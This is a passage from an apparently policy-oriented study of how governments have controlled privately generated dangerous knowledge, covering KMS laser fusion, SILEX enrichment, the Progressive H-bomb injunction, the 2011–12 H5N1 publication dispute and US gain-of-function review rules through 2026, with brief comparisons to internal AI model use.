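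### Laser fusion at KMS Industries

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a research company in Michigan, consulted the Commission about work that Part 26 would have covered. The company was exploring how to use powerful lasers to start fusion reactions in small fuel pellets, as a possible energy source. The same research could help a weapons designer, so a private company was once again producing born-secret information.

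KMS spent its own money on laser fusion, but it had close ties to the government. The idea came from Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist who had worked at Los Alamos. According to the science magazine Scienceline, the Commission asked him to attend a Soviet fusion conference in 1968 but showed no interest when he came back excited about lasers. The Defense Department then paid for his theoretical studies, and he later approached Keeve Siegel, the physics professor turned entrepreneur who ran KMS. Brueckner recalled in an interview for the American Institute of Physics that he also had a classified contract with the Commission.

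KMS was not alone. In a November 1970 note, *Laser Classification Panel Information Meeting*, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that American scientists outside the government's programme seemed to be following some of the same paths as government weapons designers, and so were straying into classified work.

The Commission did not tell KMS to stop. Having given up on Part 26, it went back to the no-cost contract, which it had used in the 1950s. The government paid nothing, and the company agreed to the government's controls on what it could disclose. The contract gave the Commission a legal basis for control that did not depend on its disputed reading of the Act. Two years earlier, the Commission's General Counsel had argued against this approach. He wrote that government normally works by regulation and order, and that "control by a process of negotiation seems an inappropriate method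 of governing". He also worried that the Commission could not treat companies equally if it bargained with each of them separately. These were reasonable objections, but a negotiated contract had a great practical advantage, because a company that had signed it was unlikely to challenge it in court.

Brueckner did run into the secrecy system when he applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970. Three months later the Patent Office put the application under a secrecy order, which lasted until October 1974. The office then refused the patent because it considered the invention useful only in an atomic weapon. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal in June 1980. By then the Energy Department supported Brueckner. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the department told the court that Congress had meant inventions with both civilian and military uses to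 be patentable for the civilian ones.

The experiments went ahead much faster than the patent. KMS Fusion, the company formed in 1971 to do the work, compressed its first fuel targets in July 1973. On 1 May 1974 it produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of Congress. It was also free to publicise the result, and Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported that the parent company had announced it in a press release on 13 May. Secrecy rules evidently did not prevent a small private firm from reaching a milestone before the government's own laboratories, although nobody can say how much faster the firm might have moved without the rules. Soon afterwards KMS Fusion began sending its own proposals to the Commission.

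### SILEX and the question of how often

Australian scientists developed SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation) in 1992, according to *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). USEC, an American enrichment company, acquired the process from an Australian company, Silex Systems. On 26 June 2001 the Energy Department announced that it had classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. Officials explained that SILEX could enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power stations, according to *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) in the FAS newsletter Secrecy News. The process was also reputed to be cheaper than existing methods.

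Under its 1998 rules, the department had to announce in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that it had classified private information. The SILEX notice was the first such announcement. An official called the classification process "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest it.

The owners had good reason to cooperate because they wanted to use SILEX commercially in the United States, where nobody can run an enrichment plant without the government's permission. A company account, Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*, presents the classification as a step towards market. The classification followed a May 2000 agreement between the American and Australian governments. Both governments classified the technology, since an American secrecy order alone could not have bound scientists in Sydney. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear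 plants, later granted General Electric-Hitachi a licence for a SILEX plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, although FAS and other arms-control advocates had argued that the process made it too easy for nuclear weapons to spread.

Private work on classified technology continues despite the secrecy, under close supervision. Global Laser Enrichment's *Request for Approval of Disposal Method of Classified Matter* shows that the company had to send two federal agencies a disposal plan, with pictures, for approval before it could throw away old equipment from the project. In 2016 the company agreed to buy more than 200,000 tonnes of depleted uranium from the Energy Department for a possible second plant, in Paducah, Kentucky.

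Andrew Weston-Dawkes, director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification, told FAS that he knew offhand of at least one use of this power besides SILEX, on a different laser method of enriching uranium. Secrecy News had reported in 2001 that SILEX was the first case in over twenty years, and later called it the only case ever, a claim it had to correct. Weston-Dawkes's predecessor, Bryan Siebert, recalled that some of KMS Fusion's technology had counted as classified long before. Weston-Dawkes added that officials had often approached people in the private sector whose work needed a classification review. He cited a 1972 public notice in which the Commission told anyone who had demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to get in touch for guidance.

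The patent system gives a higher count. The House Committee on Government Operations found that in a single year the Energy Department had renewed 1,117 secrecy orders on patent applications. The government owned 924 of these inventions, and the department had acted for foreign governments on another 117. The remaining 76 belonged to private owners, and all 76 contained Restricted Data. Orders on private applications lasted eleven years on average. Some of the private owners, like Brueckner, had probably worked with government secrets before, so the number who had discovered nuclear secrets independently was probably lower than 76.

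The government seems to have openly classified a private company's technology only a handful of times, and to have quietly held back dozens of private inventions at the patent office. A Federation of American Scientists review, written twenty years after the SILEX decision, still gave 2001 as the most recent use of the power over private information. The KMS and SILEX cases suggest that the power is rarely used in good part because companies settle before officials need to invoke it, so rare use does not necessarily mean that the power is unimportant.

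### *United States v. Progressive*

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, set out to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He read the open literature, much of it by government scientists, and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees. The government never argued that he had seen classified documents or that anyone had stolen them. He and his editors wanted to show that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security, and that citizens could not judge nuclear policy without this kind of information.

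The government learned of the article because the magazine sent it a copy. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor asked the Energy Department to check its technical accuracy. Officials concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

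Warren then had to decide whether to keep the order in place while the case went on. American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court had left a very narrow exception for cases such as a newspaper revealing troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it had refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam.

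The magazine argued that its article contained only public information. The government replied that some of it had never been public, and that even public facts can become secret when someone selects the right ones and combines them. On 26 March, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted the government an injunction. Judge Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because those documents were historical and the government had shown little danger in them beyond embarrassment. The most important difference, in his view, was that Congress had passed no law against publishing them, while the Atomic Energy Act covered a magazine that "communicates" Restricted Data. He added that he would have granted the injunction even without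 the Act.

Warren did not think that the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement. Making one takes a large industry and many talented scientists, and only five countries had done it. But he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

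The ruling rests on this comparison, which is also its weakest part. Warren himself found that publication would save time for a country that already had the industry and the scientists. Several more things would have to go wrong before anyone died, and he did not try to estimate how likely they were. A judge who considers only how bad the worst outcome would be will rule against almost any technical article on a dangerous enough subject. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams made a related complaint to the House Committee on Government Operations. He thought the government should have to prove that publication would surely cause direct and immediate harm, not just that the material belonged to a restricted category.

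Warren was reluctant to issue the injunction. Before it took effect, he offered the parties mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested an out-of-court settlement to him and warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not accept the offer that afternoon, and he issued the injunction. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

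Two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for years because somebody had declassified them by mistake. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found one of them. The government agreed that one of the two reports revealed everything it was trying to keep out of the magazine. The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, but in June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused. Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, and he held that a clerical error did not put them in the public domain. He dismissed recent press articles on the subject as speculation. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* counts more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts that had revealed at least one of the protected ideas without the government trying to stop any of them.

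### How the case ended

The magazine appealed. In July the Supreme Court refused to order the appeals court to speed up the case, because the magazine had been slow to file its papers, and the appeals court heard it on 13 September. On 27 August, before the hearing, Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer with an amateur interest in nuclear weapons, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a long letter containing substantially the same restricted information as Morland's article. The Energy Department tried to warn everyone who had received it. On 15 September the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* printed it. The government had not known that this paper had the letter, so no order applied to it.

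On 17 September the Justice Department asked the courts to dismiss both cases because there was no longer any secret to protect. *The Progressive* had by then been under court order for a little over six months. The appeals court never ruled, so Warren's opinion remains the only one on the central question. It comes from a trial court at a preliminary stage, and Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton policy article, that it is not binding. Nobody knows whether a higher court would have agreed with him. Warren wrote that many in the press expected appeal judges to find the risk too great to permit publication, as he had, but the Pentagon Papers decision gives some reason to doubt that they would have.

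The government and the defendants settled in September 1980. The government released about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers and promised not to prosecute anyone. The defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000, a large sum for a small magazine, which may have deterred other magazines from taking the same risk.

The Energy Department told the House Committee on Government Operations that the Act had proved an effective legal mechanism, because two judges had enforced it, and that "unfortunate factual developments" had defeated the government. Representative Paul McCloskey answered that the law had not suppressed the information. He asked the department's lawyer, Eric Fygi, whether the threat of using the law was now a better weapon than the law itself. "That may very well be true," Fygi said. McCloskey's argument is stronger, because the injunction was meant to keep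 other countries from learning the information, and the judges' agreement did not achieve that.

The lawsuit may even have made matters worse. To win the injunction, the government set aside its usual ban on comment, and the Secretary of Defense and a consultant to the Energy Department swore in public statements that Morland's article was broadly correct. Without those statements, a country that came across the article in a small political magazine might not have known whether to believe it.

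### What the government could offer and what it could demand

The companies accepted secrecy for decades, while the restraint on the magazine collapsed within months. Both were subject to the same Act and had information that the government considered dangerous. But KMS and the owners of SILEX wanted things that only the government could give them, such as patents, permits and a licence to build a plant. They could also make money from a secret, since a company can sell enriched uranium without explaining the process. Morland and Hansen wanted readers, so the government had nothing to offer them in exchange for silence. It also could not find every copy of Hansen's 18-page letter.

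Like the companies and unlike the magazine, a developer that uses an AI model internally profits from keeping its methods secret. But an enrichment company eventually has to apply for a licence, while a software company can start using a new model without applying for anything.

The government also depended heavily on people coming forward. KMS consulted the Commission voluntarily, and *The Progressive* mailed its article to the Energy Department. Officials told the House committee that the Act does not forbid a private citizen from merely possessing Restricted Data. They also could not make private researchers who had never had access to government secrets submit their work for review before publishing it, so the government might not hear about a discovery until it was in print.

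The Act requires anyone who makes an invention useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy to either apply for a patent, which the Energy Department can inspect, or send the department a full description within six months. This applies even to inventors who don't intend to publish or sell anything. It is the only rule in these episodes that covers a discovery its owner means to keep in-house, but it works only if the inventor recognises that the rule applies.

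## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that people seldom catch but often die from, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. A ferret's airways resemble a human's, so the altered virus might also have spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for both projects. When the teams tried to publish, the American and Dutch governments intervened with far weaker tools than those the Atomic Energy Act gives the US Energy Department.

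### From grant to manuscript

The virologists wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve in nature into a virus that starts a pandemic. They were open about this aim. In The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the Dutch political scientist Koos van der Bruggen recalls that Fouchier had applied for NIH money to study this question four or five years before he announced his result. Fouchier's laboratory raised its containment level for the work and followed Dutch and American rules, and van der Bruggen knew of no complaint that it had broken any. But these rules were mainly about keeping the virus inside the laboratory, and the dispute was about publishing the method.

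Advice on that question did exist. A voluntary code of conduct on biosecurity had been in place in the Netherlands since 2007, and Fouchier had sat on its advisory board. In the United States, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, had proposed a system in June 2007 for overseeing "dual-use research of concern", the board's term for research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misuse to threaten health, agriculture or the environment. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

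The papers therefore reached the board through the journals. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a report from the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), explains that leading journals had agreed in 2003 that some information was too dangerous to publish, although they could not say in advance which. The editors consulted NIH under that policy, and NIH consulted the board. The board had faced a similar choice in 2005 and supported publishing two papers on the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic.

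### The request to withhold methods

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the teams' general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The US health department agreed and passed the advice on to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. Board members told CIDRAP News (*US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*) that they knew of no earlier recommendation like it in the life sciences. They mainly feared that someone would make the virus on purpose. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes accidents in other laboratories that might copy the experiments as a secondary concern at that stage.

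The board did want the main finding published. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, and health officials needed the warning. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted an idea hazard and tried to contain a data hazard.

The compromise depended on getting the missing details to the people who could use them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that many flu researchers needed the details, especially those already working with related strains. In a statement of 20 December 2011, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Appendix B* (2013), the NIH said that the government was working on a way to give such people secure access. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted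 a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

### Why vetted scientists could not get the details

The government had no system for sharing the details when the board made its request, and it failed to build one in the next three months. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for the details and no agency was willing to run one.

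Physicists had managed something similar in 1940, when Gregory Breit's committee sent sensitive fission papers to a few researchers. Those researchers were a small circle who mostly feared the same enemy. The people who needed the flu papers included virologists and health officials around the world, especially in countries where H5N1 was circulating in poultry. Somebody would have had to choose the recipients, send them the details and make sure they told nobody else. The Energy Department can do this for nuclear data because it has clearances, access permits and criminal penalties, but none of these applies to a health ministry in another country.

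US export law made matters worse. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* explains that research information not published openly falls under export controls, so scientists need a licence even to discuss it with someone abroad. Removing the methods from the papers would therefore have cut off the foreign health experts the board meant to keep informed.

*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) also describes diplomatic objections to withholding the methods. Under a 2011 international agreement, countries where flu strains emerge share virus samples and expect to benefit from the research that follows. NIH's director, Francis Collins, warned the board that withholding the methods could endanger this agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help anyone acquire biological weapons, but also commits them to exchanging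 biological knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. A government that hid a method it considered useful for weapons might even be suspected of developing them.

In February 2012, at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries supported full publication.

Enemark later proposed a way to share such research without publishing it. A government would license a researcher to send the complete paper to a list of named recipients, and would then pass it to every state in the Biological Weapons Convention so that nobody could suspect a secret programme. That would answer the diplomatic objection, but it would also give the method to well over a hundred governments. The scheme might keep the method from amateurs and terrorists for a while, but it would not keep it from states.

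### The board changes its mind

The board met again behind closed doors on 29 and 30 March 2012. It had revised versions of both papers, unpublished data and a classified security briefing. The members voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought that nobody could soon do harm with the revised papers, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. The majority also expected that knowledge of the mutations would help health officials judge which wild strains were dangerous. They worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the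 United States withheld the information.

To the six dissenters, Fouchier's viruses seemed as harmful as the strain he had started from, which often kills people, and his paper described how to make them. The dissenters also doubted the benefits. They argued that flu monitoring was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread, and that wild viruses might evolve along other paths, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They were probably right that the benefits would be slow to arrive. Whether the paper was dangerous depended on how harmful the virus was, and experts who had seen the same data disagreed about that.

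The vote is also a poor measure of how safe the members thought publication was. Because redaction had proved unworkable, they had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all, and a member who still preferred the December compromise could have voted either way. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board had been under pressure to reverse itself since mid-February. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH about how it had run the review, and CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* covers the agency's denial.

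The majority still said that Fouchier's paper should leave out anything that would help someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. The whole board called for a secure way to share sensitive findings, and it expected research that should not circulate widely to emerge "in the very near future".

Collins and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, but *Science* could not yet print Fouchier's, because the Dutch government had intervened.

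### The Dutch export licence

According to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), the American debate took the Dutch government by surprise. Many officials would have liked to stop the paper, but they had no law on dangerous publications. They did have a European Union regulation on exports of "dual-use items", which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its control list includes highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them, and the regulation treats an email to somebody outside the EU as an export. Because *Science* has its offices in the United States, the government told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send in his manuscript.

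No European government had used the regulation in this way before. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent the paper without a licence. He first said he did not need one, then applied under protest. The government consulted thirty experts in The Hague on 23 April and granted the licence four days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

The government denied in a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that it had banned publication, since it might well grant the licence. But a rule that forbids a scientist to send off a paper until an official agrees works much like a prior restraint. The rule was also poorly suited to the danger, because whether it applied depended on where the journal was. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally have needed no licence, even though people around the world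 could have read it within days.

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier's lawyer claimed both exemptions. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of Noord-Holland, in Haarlem, rejected both claims. It held that the regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. The court found that Fouchier had gone beyond known methods by working out which genetic changes mattered, and it took the willingness of *Science* to publish him as a sign that the result was new. It also found that the work was not basic research, because making an airborne virus was a practical goal. The judges added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

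The ruling on basic research is the more doubtful of the two. Fouchier made the virus to find out whether such a virus was possible, and many experiments would no longer count as basic research if making the thing under study were treated as a practical aim. But Fouchier had sometimes presented the project as a route to vaccines, as van der Bruggen noted, and this weakened Fouchier's claim that the research was purely basic.

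The appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in mid-2015 without deciding who was right. Erasmus had received the licence it asked for, so it had suffered no damage and had no legal interest left to defend, and the Haarlem court should not have heard the case. As with *The Progressive*, a government had used a disputed power over information and no higher court ruled on whether it had that power. Van der Bruggen suggested that a researcher who wanted a ruling would have to sue before applying for a licence or after being refused one. In October 2015 the health minister told parliament, in an answer printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2015), that the export-control system still stood and that researchers had to check before publishing whether they needed a licence.

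### Whether control at publication comes too late

Many of those involved concluded that publication was the wrong moment to intervene. The board wrote in March 2012 that scientists and officials should identify such risks early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. Dutch ministers acknowledged the same problem with their export licence in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2015). They wrote that the licence was the only legal means of stopping the paper, but that it came at the end of the project and provided no early assessment of the risk.

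They were plainly right about accidents. By the time an editor saw the papers, the viruses existed in two laboratories, and one could have escaped whether or not anyone published the work. It was also too late to hide that the experiment could be done, because Fouchier had announced his result in Malta and a second team had succeeded independently.

The argument is weaker for the methods. Fouchier and two colleagues said that the techniques for making similar viruses were already widely published, but Enemark points out that a paper that collects scattered information and explains it clearly still reduces the time and skill a reader needs. The US government had made a similar argument about Morland's article. There is also little sign that the full details had spread beyond the researchers, editors, reviewers and officials who handled the papers. Van der Bruggen recalls that Fouchier stopped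 discussing them in public while the licence was in dispute. Some details were probably still worth withholding in December 2011, and the plan failed mostly because nobody had prepared a way to share them selectively.

An earlier review would have left time for that preparation. Van der Bruggen cautions that scientists cannot know in advance what they will find, and that Fouchier's team was surprised to succeed. He therefore wants reviews to continue throughout a project. But the grant was to find out whether H5N1 could become airborne, so a reviewer needed only to ask what should happen if it could.

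Others credit the dispute with bringing about review at an earlier stage of research. The American evidence for this is good. The board's 2007 proposal for such review had gone unanswered for more than four years. On 29 March 2012, the day the board reconvened, the government issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research of this kind while it was still under way. The board linked the new policy to the urgency of its recent deliberations. Later American measures had other causes too, including a run of accidents in federal laboratories in the summer of 2014.

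The dispute arose only because the virologists wanted to publish. Journal editors sent the papers for a security review, years after the funding began. A company that uses an AI model internally does not need a journal editor's approval.

The same controversy changed much less in the Netherlands. The Royal Academy proposed a permanent committee to advise researchers on security risks from the start of a project. The ministers agreed that early assessment was desirable but saw no need for a new body. They left the task to the institutions' own safety officers and let researchers choose whether to consult the foreign ministry, so a Dutch scientist could still finish a risky project before anyone in government looked at it.

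## US review of risky life-science research, 2012 to 2026

The US government began to review dangerous biology research in the laboratory, instead of waiting for a manuscript, under a policy issued on 29 March 2012. It issued further policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024, and in July 2026 it replaced them all with one that bans federal funding for some experiments. These rules cover the creation of a hazard, which nuclear secrecy law does not, so a virologist with a federal grant may need approval before she starts an experiment. In that respect the biology rules are a closer precedent for governing the internal use of AI models, because the review does not depend on anything leaving the laboratory.

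### How a project goes through review

The 2012 policy set duties for federal agencies, and the 2014 policy set them for universities and other institutions that take federal money. Both concerned dual-use research of concern, and they applied only to certain types of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the health department's oversight, describes a procedure with four steps:

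1. The researcher checks whether the project involves a listed agent and a listed type of experiment, and flags it if so.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, called an institutional review entity, decides whether the project is dual-use research of concern and assesses the risk.
3. If the project qualifies, the institution and the researcher write a risk-mitigation plan.
4. The federal agency that pays for the work reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.

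A plan can change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, or require tests of whether medicines work against the agent, none of which an editor can do after receiving a finished manuscript. According to GAO's 2026 audit, *High Risk Research*, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. Agencies reported to the White House on the projects they judged to be of concern and on the safeguards, but the public did not get these reports.

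A list makes the first step easy because researchers know whether they have a listed agent, such as Ebola virus. But it leaves out whatever officials have not thought of. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents, about planned work that could enhance the virus behind COVID-19. The program had not listed that virus because doing so would have slowed testing and treatment during the pandemic. In November 2021 it added hybrids of the COVID-19 virus and the earlier SARS virus. The list still did not cover the hybrid of two COVID-19 virus strains that Boston University researchers reported making in October 2022.

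### The 2017 framework and its four projects

The government treated the experiments that worried people most differently. In autumn 2014 it stopped funding work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause ended in 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has made it more transmissible or more virulent. This definition does not rely on a list, but it excludes pathogens found in nature. The framework also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine development.

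Under the framework, an agency considering a proposal had to refer it to a departmental group if the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such a pathogen. The group applied eight criteria, including whether the pathogen could credibly start a pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. The group then advised the agency, which could ignore the advice but had to report its decision to the group and to the White House science office.

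GAO found that, as of July 2025, NIH had referred only four projects to the health department for review. Researchers modified three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding. *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, the official record from ASPR, the department's preparedness agency, shows that two of the four had already passed scientific review in 2013 and were then held up by the funding pause. So the department reviewed only two new proposals in more than seven years.

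Early review helped make one of the new proposals, an influenza project, safer. The group was willing to accept it with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers had switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. At least some of the research went ahead without the most dangerous part. With so few cases, it is hard to say how often a review would end this well.

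The low number could mean that such experiments are rare, or that agencies failed to refer them. The count of 200 to 300 projects a year with listed agents doesn't show which, because a project can use a dangerous virus without enhancing it. In 2023 GAO concluded that the health department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. The framework gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that some people could read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". NIH officials said the criteria were clear enough, but the NIH institute that funds most of this work had written its own guidance on them, which advised staff to refer doubtful cases.

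For example, NIH did not refer for review a grant proposal from the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that studied SARS-like coronaviruses in bats. Its officials reasoned that the newly found viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens, because nobody had shown that they could infect humans, and that the planned experiments were not expected to make them more dangerous to people. Each step follows from the framework's wording, but the framework handled unfamiliar viruses poorly, because the less anyone knew about a virus, the harder it was to bring it under review.

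The auditors also objected that the department did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria, so GAO could not judge whether they had the necessary expertise. Officials replied that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in this research, and that they had to protect researchers' unpublished ideas. These are good reasons to withhold names, but weaker reasons to withhold the reviewers' range of expertise. GAO recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated" and publish whatever was not sensitive, but by December 2025 the department had done neither.

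### The 2024 merger and the 2025 executive order

In May 2024 the White House science office merged the rules for dual-use research with those for enhanced pathogens. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than a 2023 proposal. Under NIH's plan, a researcher who thought a project might qualify for either kind of oversight would take it to one committee, the institutional review entity, which would place it in Category 1, Category 2 or neither.

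Both sides of the long-running debate over stricter controls were fairly content with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long wanted such controls, gave it an A minus in an interview with *The New York Times* (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but complained that the public would still learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins who worries more about losing useful research, thought the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

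The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had written their procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). That same week, President Trump issued an executive order that pre-empted it. In its *Implementation Update*, NIH withdrew its plans for the policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more dangerous by giving it new or stronger traits. In June, NIH began to suspend existing projects.

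### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, turned the suspension into a lasting ban on federal funding. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 by name. It also drops the list of agents. A "biological agent" is now any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food, water, equipment or the environment. The government will not fund research with such an agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could have significant negative consequences for society:

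1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

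The first outcome includes the creation of "mirror" organisms, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. The fourth would cover the 2011 bird flu experiments. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern, and for research in other foreign countries by institutions or individuals of concern.

The policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" includes an information hazard, and researchers must consider informational risks as well as biological ones. An experiment could therefore lose its funding because of what other people might learn from it, even if the laboratory is safe.

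Research that might produce one of the seven outcomes, but is not clearly dangerous enough to be banned, goes to review. The researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls into the banned or the reviewed group. If it might, the researcher and the institutional committee, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise, do an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying. If an agency is considering the proposal, they add a full assessment and a risk-mitigation plan, which must show how the researchers will avoid dangerous gain-of-function work rather than how they will do it safely. The agency sends both to a new independent review body that serves the whole government. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases.

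After a project is funded, the institutional committee checks it at least once a year. If the work is found to meet the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the committee, the institution's designated contact and the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may hold an institution responsible for one employee's violation. The review body may also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous.

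Several of these provisions address the criticisms from 2023. The government must publish the reviewers' names, and the body must report each year on its recommendations. The policy also defines research as having "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. It does not explain how the government will protect named reviewers from the threats that officials had described to GAO. The body's members will include government officials who advise the funding agencies, so it will be independent of the particular agency that wants to fund a project but not of the government.

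One part of the policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance for researchers, and another gives them 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended in mid-November if counted from the date on the policy. The review body was due in October. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the suspended projects as paused until NIH had set its own requirements, and there is no clear sign that agencies have since met either deadline. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, research that might well pass the new review remains stopped along with research that the policy bans.

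### Why the policy could prove too lax or too strict

Lipsitch, now at Stanford, was less impressed than he had been in 2024. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as telling *Science* that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall was harsher and thought the government meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

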